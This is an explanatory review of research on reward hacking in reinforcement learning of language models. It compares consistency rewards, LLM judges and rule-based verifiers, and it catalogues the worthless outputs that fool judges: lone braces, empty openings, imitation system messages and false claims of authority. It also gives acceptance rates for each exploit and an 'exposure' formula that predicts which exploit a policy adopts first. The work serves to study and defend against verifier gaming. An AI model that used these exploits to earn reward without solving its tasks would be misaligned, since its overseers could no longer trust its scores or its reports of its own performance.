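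Huang, Huang and colleagues use a different test in their method, ACRE. The model first writes its reasoning and picks an option. The training program then shuffles the options, and the model picks again, given the same question and reasoning. Suppose the reasoning concludes that the cook should whisk the eggs, which is option C at first and option A after the shuffle. A model whose choice follows from its reasoning picks whisking both times, while a model with a habit of choosing C picks a different action the second time.

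The consistency reward depends on both answers. The last column adds a point for a correct first answer and leaves out smaller rewards for format and length.

| First answer | Second answer | Consistency reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 | 2 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

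The third row addresses the most common mismatch in Video-R1. If the reasoning produces the right answer on the second try, the response earns 0.9 despite its wrong first answer, so training is less likely to suppress that reasoning. The fourth row is riskier because it can reward a repeated mistake. If every first answer in a group is wrong, and one response repeats its answer while the others switch to different wrong answers, only the repeated answer gets a positive advantage. GRPO-CARE avoids this by testing only correct responses.

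Huang, Huang and colleagues found that this small reward for consistent mistakes raised accuracy on MMVU from 64.3% at a value of 0 to 65.6% at 0.3, but a value of 0.5 lowered it to 62.9%. Replacing the 0.9 with 1.0 gave 64.5%, and replacing it with 0.8 gave 63.7%. But MMVU is also one of the benchmarks in their main results, so choosing the values by their MMVU scores probably inflates the method's score on it.

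| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO | After ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning agrees with answer, MathVista | 85.2% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| Reasoning agrees with answer, MMVU | 82.3% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Same answer after shuffling, MMVU | 31.4% | 49.8% | 74.6% |
| Same answer after shuffling, VideoMME | 12.5% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
| Average accuracy, three video benchmarks | 61.1% | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| Average accuracy, two math benchmarks | 56.8% | 58.3% | 59.8% |

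GRPO lowered agreement between reasoning and answer but made answers more stable under shuffling, so the two tests measure different things. Huang, Huang and colleagues attribute the very low starting values on the shuffling test to reasoning that ends with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)". After the shuffle, C is a different option, so even a sound argument can lead to the wrong choice. Some of ACRE's large gain on this test may therefore come from a change of wording, such as naming the action instead of its letter. The gains in agreement, which a separate judge measured, are better evidence that the reasoning and answers fit together.

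The second answer increased GPU time by 24% in one comparison, from 4.5 to 5.6 hours. The method needs a list of options to shuffle, so it doesn't apply directly to a free-form explanation.

### Using an entailment model

An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, used one on models that answer questions from retrieved documents. These models should refuse when the documents don't contain the answer. A program recognises a refusal by its similarity to a standard apology, which is a surface check.

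In one example, the model was asked who had scored the most goals in world football. In its reasoning, it settled on Josef Bican, with 805 goals, and noted the sources to cite, but its final response said it couldn't find an answer in the search results. Sim and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to produce refusals without learning the reasoning that should justify them.

Their remedy uses the entailment model to score whether the reasoning implies the final decision to answer or refuse, and adds that score to the reward. They tested it on two models and three datasets. The share of responses whose reasoning implied the decision rose by an average of 8%. But a combined score for correct answers, justified refusals and accurate citations fell in five of the six cases, by an average of 1.2%.

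So the consistency reward involved a tradeoff here, whereas GRPO-CARE and ACRE raised both consistency and accuracy, possibly because this reward doesn't require a correct answer. Reasoning that wrongly dismisses a useful document still implies a refusal, so a model that then refuses earns the reward. The 8% may also be somewhat generous, because an entailment model supplied both the reward and the measurement.

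### A judge that compares the label with the explanation

An LLM judge can directly compare a label with its explanation. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to screen users' requests before another model answers them. It labels each request as harmful or harmless and adds a short explanation. If it flags a concern, the system passes its advice to the other model along with the request.

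They found that a reward for keyword overlap accepted contradictory outputs. In one example they print, the output begins "This is a harmless user input." but then explains that the request seeks UK venues that skip age checks, that an answer could enable underage drinking, and that promoting them would be harmful.

They replaced keyword overlap with a judge that receives the model's output and a reference output. The judge is prompted to check that each text contains exactly one valid label and that the two labels match, then to remove the labels and compare the explanations. The model's explanation must not contradict its own label or the reference explanation, and it must share at least one substantive reason with the reference. An empty or generic explanation fails. The reward is 1 if the output passes every check and 0 otherwise.

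A made-up request shows how this differs from simpler checks. A user asks, "How do I kill a Python process that has stopped responding?" The reference label is harmless, because the user only wants to close a frozen program. The guard model writes four outputs:

> A. This is a harmless user input. The user wants to close a frozen program, which is a routine task.
>
> B. This is a harmless user input. The user wants to kill an animal, and an answer would enable cruelty.
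>
> C. Trustworthiness concern: harmful. The user wants to kill an animal, and an answer would enable cruelty.
>
> D. This is a harmless user input. Trustworthiness concern: harmful. The user wants to close a frozen program, which is a routine task.

The string match in the table checks whether the correct label appears anywhere in the output. The label comparison requires exactly one label and compares it with the reference. The judge follows the prompt described above and, in this example, makes no mistakes. The numbers in brackets are the GRPO advantages if these four outputs form a group.

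| Output | String match | Label comparison | Consistency judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right label, supported | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.73) |
| B: right label, contradicted | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−0.58) |
| C: wrong label | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.58) |
| D: both labels | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.58) |

The string match reinforces output D, which would be useless to any program that has to act on the label. The label comparison fixes this, but only the judge distinguishes A from B. The judge needs the reference to reject output C, whose explanation fits its label and would pass a test of agreement alone.

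Code can exactly count labels and compare them with a reference. A safer design might run the label comparison in code first and send only A and B to the judge, which would then have fewer chances to make a mistake.

### What the guard model experiment measured

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues count a guard model's output as accurate only if the label is correct and the explanation agrees with it. After supervised training alone, the model was accurate on 69.0% of harmless requests and 97.8% of harmful ones. In the final model, accuracy rose to 95.1% on harmless requests but fell to 86.0% on harmful ones. Between the two versions, the researchers also added datasets and balanced the categories, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the judge.

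Huang, Zhuang and colleagues compared the two rewards on the same task, but only over the first six training steps, and they reported only the rewards. The keyword reward climbed quickly to almost 1.0, while the judge's reward stayed lower. They interpret the rapid rise as a clear sign of reward hacking. It could be, but a lenient check gives higher scores than a strict one even when the outputs are identical. A better test of how much a consistency judge helps would be to train both models to the end and have the same independent evaluator count the contradictions in each model's outputs.

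Son and colleagues' audit gives some idea of how well a strong judge can assess reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol and the human annotator used the same guidelines to label the reasoning in the same 400 solutions as valid, self-corrected or spurious.

| Human label | Judge: valid | Judge: self-corrected | Judge: spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 177 | 12 | 23 |
| Self-corrected | 1 | 41 | 32 |
| Spurious | 4 | 11 | 99 |

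If valid and self-corrected both count as acceptance, the judge accepted 15 of the 114 spurious solutions, an FPR of 13%. It also rejected 55 of the 286 solutions that the human annotator accepted, or 19%, so using it as a reward would withhold credit from a fair amount of sound work. None of the four models had trained against this judge, and its FPR could rise if one did.

### Comparing solutions with each other

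Son and colleagues wanted a reward for sound reasoning that needed no judge. They took 126 problems that a GRPO-trained model had solved correctly at least five times in 32 attempts. For each problem, they compared the correct solution most similar to the others with the one least similar. They found spurious reasoning in 35% of the least similar solutions and 22% of the most similar. The largest difference was in internal contradictions.

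Their method, RoAR, turns this similarity into a reward. It scores each solution by its average similarity to the rest of its group, based half on shared words and half on a numerical representation of meaning. Only correct solutions receive the score as a bonus. In the audit, the rate of spurious reasoning was 18%, compared with 32% for ordinary GRPO. The judge's labels showed a smaller difference, 35% against 42%. In a separate audit of models with 4 billion parameters, the human labels gave 29% against 36%.

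The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The paper's headline gain is 6.0 points for the smaller model, but that comes from one training run. Two other runs with different random seeds gave a gain of 0.1 points and a loss of 0.9, so the average gain over the three runs is 1.7 points.

Similarity scores can also favour a shared mistake. One problem was to find the price of barley in a small country that trades freely at a world price of $1. At that price the country demands three bushels and produces one, so it imports two. Two solutions gave the correct price, but the one that repeatedly described the two bushels as exports had a higher similarity score than the one that correctly called them imports, and would have received a larger bonus.

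### Consistent answers with bad reasons

An answer's explanation can agree with its label and still be false. In the security policy example, a model could correctly answer "yes" but cite a paragraph that the policy doesn't contain. A test that only compares the label with the explanation would accept this output. A verifier needs the policy itself or a reliable reference explanation to catch the invented paragraph.

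Agreement also doesn't show that the explanation influenced the label. The guard model writes its label first, so the explanation can't have affected it. The model was also trained on explanations written to fit a known label. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues created these reference explanations by giving DeepSeek-R1 each request with its label and asking why the label applied. A guard model trained this way could flag every request that contains the word "kill" and still write a fitting explanation each time, and a consistency judge without a reference would find nothing wrong.

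Reasoning written before the label can affect the model's choice, but it may not. ACRE keeps the reasoning fixed and changes the options. A more direct test of influence would keep the question fixed, replace the reasoning with an argument for a different label, and see whether the label changes. If the label stays the same, the model probably chooses it for other reasons, even if its own explanations always agree with its labels.

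## Rule-based verifiers and judge models compared in mathematics

In mathematics, a rule and a judge can be compared fairly because both can do the same job of deciding whether a final answer equals a known reference answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of verifier on a fixed set of answers, then used them as rewards in training. Most of the judges are small by current standards because the work dates from May 2025, although it appeared at a conference in 2026.

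For the fixed set, they took 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets and collected 8,000 answers from language models. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference and labelled it right or wrong. On a sample of 1,000 answers, two human annotators almost always agreed with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

### What the rules miss

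The table gives the recall of three widely used rule-based verifiers on answers from a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The verifiers' precision was at least 99% on every dataset.

| Verifier | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mostly string matching) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math (interprets formulas) | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
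| Hugging Face Math-Verify (interprets formulas) | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

The often-quoted average of 86% therefore applies only to the simplest of the three rule-based verifiers, which rejects 14% of correct answers. A verifier that can interpret formulas rejects 7%.

Some of the remaining misses are hard to fix with more rules. One problem was to count how many times the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross inside it. The verifier rejected the model's answer, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, even though it equals the reference answer, the binomial coefficient C(n, 4).

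The rules had lower recall on answers from stronger models, and Huang and colleagues think this is because these models solve harder problems, whose answers can take more complicated forms. A rule that works well at the start of training may therefore reject more correct answers as the policy improves. The rules did much worse outside mathematics. On a dataset that includes physics and finance questions, the three verifiers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

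*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The audit found that 38.5% of them were correct.

### A judge that rechecks the rejected answers

Because the rules rarely accept a wrong answer, Huang and colleagues kept them and added a judge model only for answers the rules reject. In this hybrid verifier, an answer that passes the rules is rewarded immediately. Otherwise, the judge's verdict becomes the reward. Their first judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training for the job.

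| Verifier, averaged over the four datasets | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rules (Math-Verify) | 99.5% | 92.9% |
| Small judge alone | 97.5% | 76.1% |
| Hybrid of the two | 98.0% | 95.7% |

On its own, the small judge missed about a quarter of the correct answers, far more than the rules did. Huang and colleagues attribute this to small models overthinking easy cases. In the hybrid, the rules handle the easy cases, and the judge checks only the answers they reject. On MATH, the rules accepted 95.1% of correct answers and the judge recovered about 51% of the rest, for a total of 97.6% (0.951 + 0.049 × 0.51).

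They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the DeepscaleR problems, in groups of eight and without a KL penalty. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with the rule-based reward and to 57.3 with the hybrid. The judge added 25.7% to the training time. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of a single run, so the 2.3-point gap could partly be luck. However, a separate system described by Gupta and Joshi, which also sends only rejected answers to a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, gained 2.6 to 2.8 points.

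The rules reject worthless outputs, but the hybrid then sends everything they reject to the judge. Every attempted exploit therefore reaches the judge, and the rules' high precision offers no protection against those the judge accepts.

### The more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues then trained the small judge. They had a larger model answer 1,000 problems eight times each, had GPT-4o mark the answers, and had the judge write eight assessments of each answer. They kept the assessments whose verdict matched GPT-4o's, removed duplicates, and fine-tuned the judge on the remaining 20,000 or so. On answers that the rules had rejected, the judge's recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

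They put the fine-tuned judge into the hybrid and started training again. To check the reward, they sampled 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o, as the gold judge, score the policy's answers. These scores were not used in the reward. The training reward and the gold score stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward jumped, the gold score eventually fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy collapsed.

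Most of the policy's exploits were either a lone symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long run of random characters. In one case, the policy submitted only an opening brace when the reference answer was 0.3. In its written reasoning, the judge treated the brace as the set {0.3}, in effect adding the reference answer to the submission. It then accepted the submission on the grounds that a set containing one number is equivalent to that number.

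The same thing happened on two other datasets. The table compares the rules, the hybrid with the fine-tuned judge, and the hybrid with a judge that the policy didn't exploit. That last judge is the original small model in the first row and General-Verifier, which another team had fine-tuned, in the other two.

| Training data | Before training | Rules | Hybrid, unexploited judge | Hybrid, fine-tuned judge | Exploitation visible from |
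|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 | step 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 | step 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 | step 200 |

The 55.6 in the first row is from the best checkpoint, so it does not show the collapse. On the science questions, the policy scored slightly lower than before training.

### Thirteen kinds of worthless answer

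Huang and colleagues next tested how easily they could fool various judges. They wrote 13 kinds of worthless submission and paired one of each kind with each of 471 problems. Some submissions were single symbols or random characters. Others asserted that the answer was correct, for instance by claiming special authority, imitating a system message or introducing a justification without giving one. The table shows the share of submissions that each judge accepted.

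| Judge | Lone symbols | Random characters | Claim with an empty justification | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.4% | 0.4% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 5.5% | 77.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 5.1% | 37.8% | 12.0% |
| Original small judge | 23.6% | 20.8% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
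| The same judge, fine-tuned | 29.5% | 10.6% | 27.6% | 18.8% |
| General-Verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Larger models were usually harder to fool, but size mattered less than the type of model. The 72-billion-parameter mathematics version of Qwen2.5 accepted more worthless answers than the 1.5-billion-parameter general version. The general 72-billion-parameter version accepted 1.2% of worthless answers on average, but 10% of the imitation system messages.

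Fine-tuning raised the small judge's average acceptance rate for worthless answers by half. Its acceptance rate for random characters halved, yet the policy still learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge with them. The original judge also accepted many worthless answers, but the policy never exploited it in this experiment. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the original judge's flaws.

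### A judge that gives only a verdict

The xVerify models almost never failed. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 14 ordinary language models on 43,204 labelled examples to say whether a response matches a reference answer. Huang and colleagues call xVerify "discriminative" because it outputs only a verdict. They use "generative" for judges that write out their reasoning first. The terms are a little loose, since xVerify also generates text, though very little.

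Another hybrid run used xVerify-3B as the judge. The training reward and GPT-4o's score differed by at most 0.004 at the reported checkpoints, the last at step 550. The fine-tuned judge had failed at about step 450. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7% with xVerify-3B, compared with 15.3% for the rule-based verifier and 20.4% for the first hybrid.

That was one run, and its policy might never have tried an exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) set a harder test by teaching a policy to produce exploits before reinforcement learning began. No exploit took hold in any of six runs against xVerify-0.5B.

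However, a verifier that resists exploits doesn't necessarily produce a much better policy. Gupta and Joshi report another comparison in which using xVerify instead of Math-Verify as the reward improved results by only 0.8 points, even though xVerify was a far more accurate classifier.

### Empty openings and punctuation

Zhao and colleagues found the problem by accident in 2025, when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. Although the judge had the reference answers, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply despite a small KL penalty.

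The trained policy then responded to 5,000 new questions. For 94% of them, the whole response was the same two-word heading for a thought process. Most of the rest were sentences promising to solve the problem step by step. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses.

To find out how common the weakness was, they tested 12 judges on ten such inputs, using more than 18,000 questions from five benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. Four inputs were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the other six were openings with nothing after them, including the word for "solution" in four languages. The average below covers all inputs and benchmarks, and the worst case is the highest rate for any one input on any one benchmark.

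| Judge | Fine-tuned as a verifier | Average FPR | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | No | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | No | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | Yes | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | Yes | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | No | 6.0% | 37.3% |
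| Multi-sub RM | Yes | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-32B | Yes | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM-7B | Yes | 0.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o's weakness matters for the earlier experiments because Huang and colleagues used the model as their gold judge. If it accepted some of the policy's exploits, true answer quality fell even further than the gold score did, and their evidence understates the exploitation. The weakness is a greater concern for the xVerify run, where the two judges could agree because both were wrong, but the rising AIME accuracy makes that unlikely.

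### Training a judge on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues built the two Master-RM judges in the table to try to fix this weakness. They started with the training data for an existing judge, Multi-sub RM, which has 160,000 answers labelled YES or NO. They picked 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o mini solve each one step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically restates the goal of the problem without solving any of it. They labelled these sentences NO, added them to the original data, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined set.

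The 7-billion-parameter judge had an average FPR of only 0.1% on the ten test inputs, even though none of them appeared in the new examples. It also didn't become noticeably harsher on real answers. Its agreement with human annotators was almost the same as Multi-sub RM's (a kappa of 0.90 against 0.91). Its accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test of judges, was 94.5% against Multi-sub RM's 95.0%, and on the harder version it was 84.4% against 82.5%.

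Most of the improvement, however, came from training on ordinary labelled answers. Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B both started from Qwen2.5-7B, which had an average FPR of 12.6%. Training on ordinary labelled answers cut that to 1.1%, and adding truncated answers cut it to 0.1%. The truncated answers reduced the worst-case FPR by more, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Qwen2.5-72B, the same judge that had accepted empty headings in the collapsed run, labeled the ordinary answers. This apparently did little harm, probably because the policy's answers were real attempts at the questions and would rarely have triggered the judge's worst mistakes.

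It is less certain that Master-RM would hold up when used to train a policy. Gupta and Joshi point out that it was tested only offline. The test inputs also resembled the examples added to its training data, because both contained little or nothing beyond the start of an answer. A policy could learn to produce something quite different, such as a confident wrong answer in an unusual format.

### Why some judges resist

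Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for xVerify's robustness. The first is that a judge that writes out its reasoning is easier to exploit, because a misleading submission can distort the reasoning and therefore the verdict, as in the case of the brace and the set {0.3}. The second is that training a model simply to choose between correct and incorrect teaches it to ignore superficial features.

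Zhao and colleagues found that limiting a judge to a short output isn't enough to make it reject worthless inputs. They told the general-purpose judges to reply with only YES or NO, and Llama 3 70B still accepted 80.6% of these inputs.

In the reverse test, four judges reasoned step by step, and a majority vote over five attempts decided each verdict. The average false positive rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12.6% to 40.4%, but that of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, and the Llama judges mostly improved too. These results rule out a simple rule that reasoning makes a judge easier to fool, but they can't isolate the effect of reasoning because the test introduced reasoning and voting together.

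Fine-tuning alone isn't enough either. General-Verifier and Omni-Judge were both fine-tuned as verifiers, but each had a worst-case rate above 50%. General-Verifier reasons step by step before its verdict, and Omni-Judge first copies out the student's final answer. The judges with the lowest rates in the two sets of tests (xVerify, Multi-sub RM and Master-RM) are fine-tuned and give only a verdict. The combination may explain their low rates, even though neither factor does so alone.

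The training data could also explain much of the difference. Chen and colleagues took their xVerify examples from many models and 17 evaluation sets and rewrote final answers using more than 1,000 patterns. The judge that failed in training had learned from one model's answers to 1,000 problems. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune the same starting model twice on the same labelled answers, once to reason before its verdict and once to give only the verdict.

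### Leaving out the question

The FPR also depends on the judge's prompt. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and showed Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the reference answer, its average FPR fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. They suspect that when large judges see the question, they solve it themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the submitted one.

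Differences in setup may explain an apparent conflict about model size. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B was much easier to fool than Qwen2.5-7B, while Huang and colleagues found the opposite. Huang and colleagues didn't show their untuned judges the question, and their prompt told the judge to reject nonsense.

The fine-tuned judge did get the question, so some of its extra vulnerability could come from the prompt rather than the fine-tuning. Running it without the question would show how much.

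Omitting the question isn't a dependable defence, though. On open-ended reasoning questions, it lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs to see such questions to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. Even in mathematics, Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B accepted one empty opening on 86% of problems without seeing the question. Their prompt let the judge write before giving its verdict. Zhao and colleagues tested the same opening and model, also without the question, but asked only for a verdict. The model then accepted the opening on 12.1% of MATH problems.

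### How newer judges do

Lyu and colleagues included two Qwen models from 2026 in their audit. They used one fixed submission for most kinds of exploit, because a policy in training learns particular strings rather than categories. They also measured most judges' accuracy on 1,000 ordinary answers from their policy, half of them correct.

| Judge | Accepts a lone opening brace | Accepts an empty opening | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
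|---|---|---|---|
| Original small judge | 13% | 37% | 93.3% |
| The same judge, fine-tuned | 63% | 61% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 86% | 98.7% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.4% or less | 0.4% or less | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 84.7% | 3.2% | Not measured |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.5% | Not measured |

Qwen3.6 rejected nearly every submission except the brace, which it accepted more often than any older judge in the table. Qwen3.8 accepted two of the 14 submissions, each on fewer than 2% of problems. This looks like progress, but the submissions were all known from work on older models, so they provide little evidence about weaknesses that only newer models have. The audit also ran Qwen3.6 with its reasoning mode off, and used the same settings for Qwen3.8.

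Accuracy on ordinary answers was almost useless for predicting which judges would be fooled. Qwen2.5-7B and xVerify-0.5B differ by 0.2 points in accuracy but by more than 85 points on the empty opening. Category averages can also mislead. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.3% of lone symbols in the earlier probe, which mixed several symbols, but 69% when the symbol was always an opening brace.

### What robustness means for each kind of verifier

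Gupta and Joshi use a single number to summarise a verifier's errors:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

FNR, the false negative rate, is 1 minus the recall. J is the average reward for a correct answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. If errors are random, a lower J mostly means slower learning.

They report that a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. Accuracy in the last table is the average of 1 − FPR and 1 − FNR, so J is twice the accuracy minus 1, or about 0.87 for the original small judge and 0.96 for the fine-tuned one. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different sets of answers, but the fine-tuned judge has the highest J even though it is the one that failed in training.

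Like an overall FPR, J depends on which wrong answers the policy is writing at the time. Suppose a policy solves 30% of its problems. Its real attempts earn an average reward of about 0.3, but answering with a single brace earns 0.63 from the fine-tuned judge. Training will favour the brace once the policy samples it often enough.

A rule that rejects correct answers can't be exploited in this way. The policy loses reward on some correct answers, and can only recover that reward by writing them in the form the rule recognises. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that learned to put its answers in a box for this reason, which is harmless.

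When people call rules more robust in mathematics, they mean that rules mostly fail by withholding reward from correct answers. A robust judge rarely accepts any kind of bad output that the policy can produce. But a model can also fail mainly by rejecting correct answers, and rules can accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They also describe a rule-based checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more, and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) shows that realistic bugs in rule-based verifiers can let whole groups of wrong answers pass.

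A rule's errors are also easier to find before training than a judge's. A team can have the current policy answer some problems and read the answers that the rule rejects. This may not reveal a judge's worst mistake, because the policy may not yet have written the output that triggers it.

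## Which of a judge's mistakes a model learns to exploit

A judge can have a serious flaw that a policy never learns to exploit. GRPO reinforces a worthless output only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so a judge that always accepts a lone brace doesn't affect the training of a policy that never writes one. Tests of the judge alone measure only how often it accepts the brace. Lyu and colleagues also measured how often the policy writes each kind of worthless output, and used both figures to predict which flaw the policy would exploit first.

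### Exposure

They call the combined measure exposure. It is the number of rewards that a pattern can expect to earn in one training step, given how the policy behaves before training:

exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs with the pattern × FPR for that pattern

Their training runs sampled 256 outputs per step, eight for each of 32 problems. If 4% of outputs are a lone opening brace and the judge accepts the brace 63% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.63, or about 6.5 rewarded exploits per step. If only 0.3% of outputs are a brace, the exposure with the same judge is about 0.5.

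Models seldom write these patterns unprompted. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 outputs from their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and only 19 matched any of the 14 patterns they studied. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have had an exposure below 0.03, so the researchers had to plant the patterns.

### Fourteen patterns at three doses

They first fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with the lone symbols, empty openings and false claims of correctness from the earlier tests of mathematics judges. Each of these patterns made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers made three versions of the policy and rotated the percentages, so that every pattern had each percentage once. A pattern that a judge readily accepts was therefore rare in one version and common in another.

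Each version was then trained with GRPO for 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. Four judges each graded runs on a hard set of problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts, and on an easy set, which it had solved in five to seven. Three other judges, held back to test whether the results would carry over, graded runs on the hard set only. There were 33 of these runs, plus three more without planted patterns, for a total of 36.

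A pattern counted as exploited once the share of test outputs that used it and passed the judge despite being wrong had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. The table compares three measures that Lyu and colleagues took before training. For the first four judges, the last column gives the probability that a measure ranks a random exploited pattern above a random unexploited one (0.5 is no better than guessing).

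| Measure | Highest for the first exploited pattern | Separates exploited from unexploited patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| FPR alone | 6 of 12 runs | 0.937 |
| Share of outputs alone | 2 of 12 runs | 0.847 |

FPR alone is a decent guide to which patterns are dangerous, but the pattern with the highest FPR was exploited first only half the time. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest FPR nor the highest share of outputs.

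No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs. The brace in the example would be far above that level at the 4% share and far below it at 0.3%. The effect of the dose is consistent with this, though the evidence is weaker. With the first four judges, patterns took hold in none of 112 cases at the lowest dose, two at the middle dose and seven at the highest, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

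Exposure also helps explain why more policies exploited the fine-tuned mathematics judge than the less accurate model it came from. Lyu and colleagues trained the same three policies against each judge on the hard problems. All three exploited the fine-tuned judge, but only one exploited the original, which accepts a brace or an empty opening less often. That policy was the only one with a pattern above 1.92.

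Higher exposure also meant earlier exploitation. The fitted curve puts the first exploit at roughly step 280 divided by the exposure. That is a step in the low 40s for an exposure of 6.5 and one near 600 for an exposure of 0.5, long after these runs had ended. So an exposure of 1.92 may not be safe in a longer run.

### Blocking one exploit, and pairing two

If exposure determines which pattern a model exploits first, then blocking the pattern with the highest exposure should lead the model to exploit the next one. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, and FPR alone in none. In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest FPR, and the model still exploited the same pattern first as before. In the other two they blocked the pattern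 that had been exploited first, and the model exploited another one instead, with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

Contrary to the prediction, the pattern with the highest exposure, an imitation system message, never spread. The judge accepted it 30% of the time, but was already accepting 26% of the policy's outputs overall, so the message was barely more successful than an ordinary attempt at the problem. A false claim of authority, which ranked third by exposure, spread instead.

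With 14 patterns planted at once, exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is unrealistically high. Six other runs planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher exposure while the other had either the higher FPR or the higher share. The table shows the first of two runs for each pair.

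| Judge | Pattern | Share of outputs | FPR | Exposure | Exploited from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty justification | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone opening brace | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Empty opening | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty justification | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
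| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Imitation system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

In all six runs, the model exploited the higher-exposure pattern first. The exploits appeared somewhat earlier than the fitted curve predicted, but within the range the researchers had recorded in advance.

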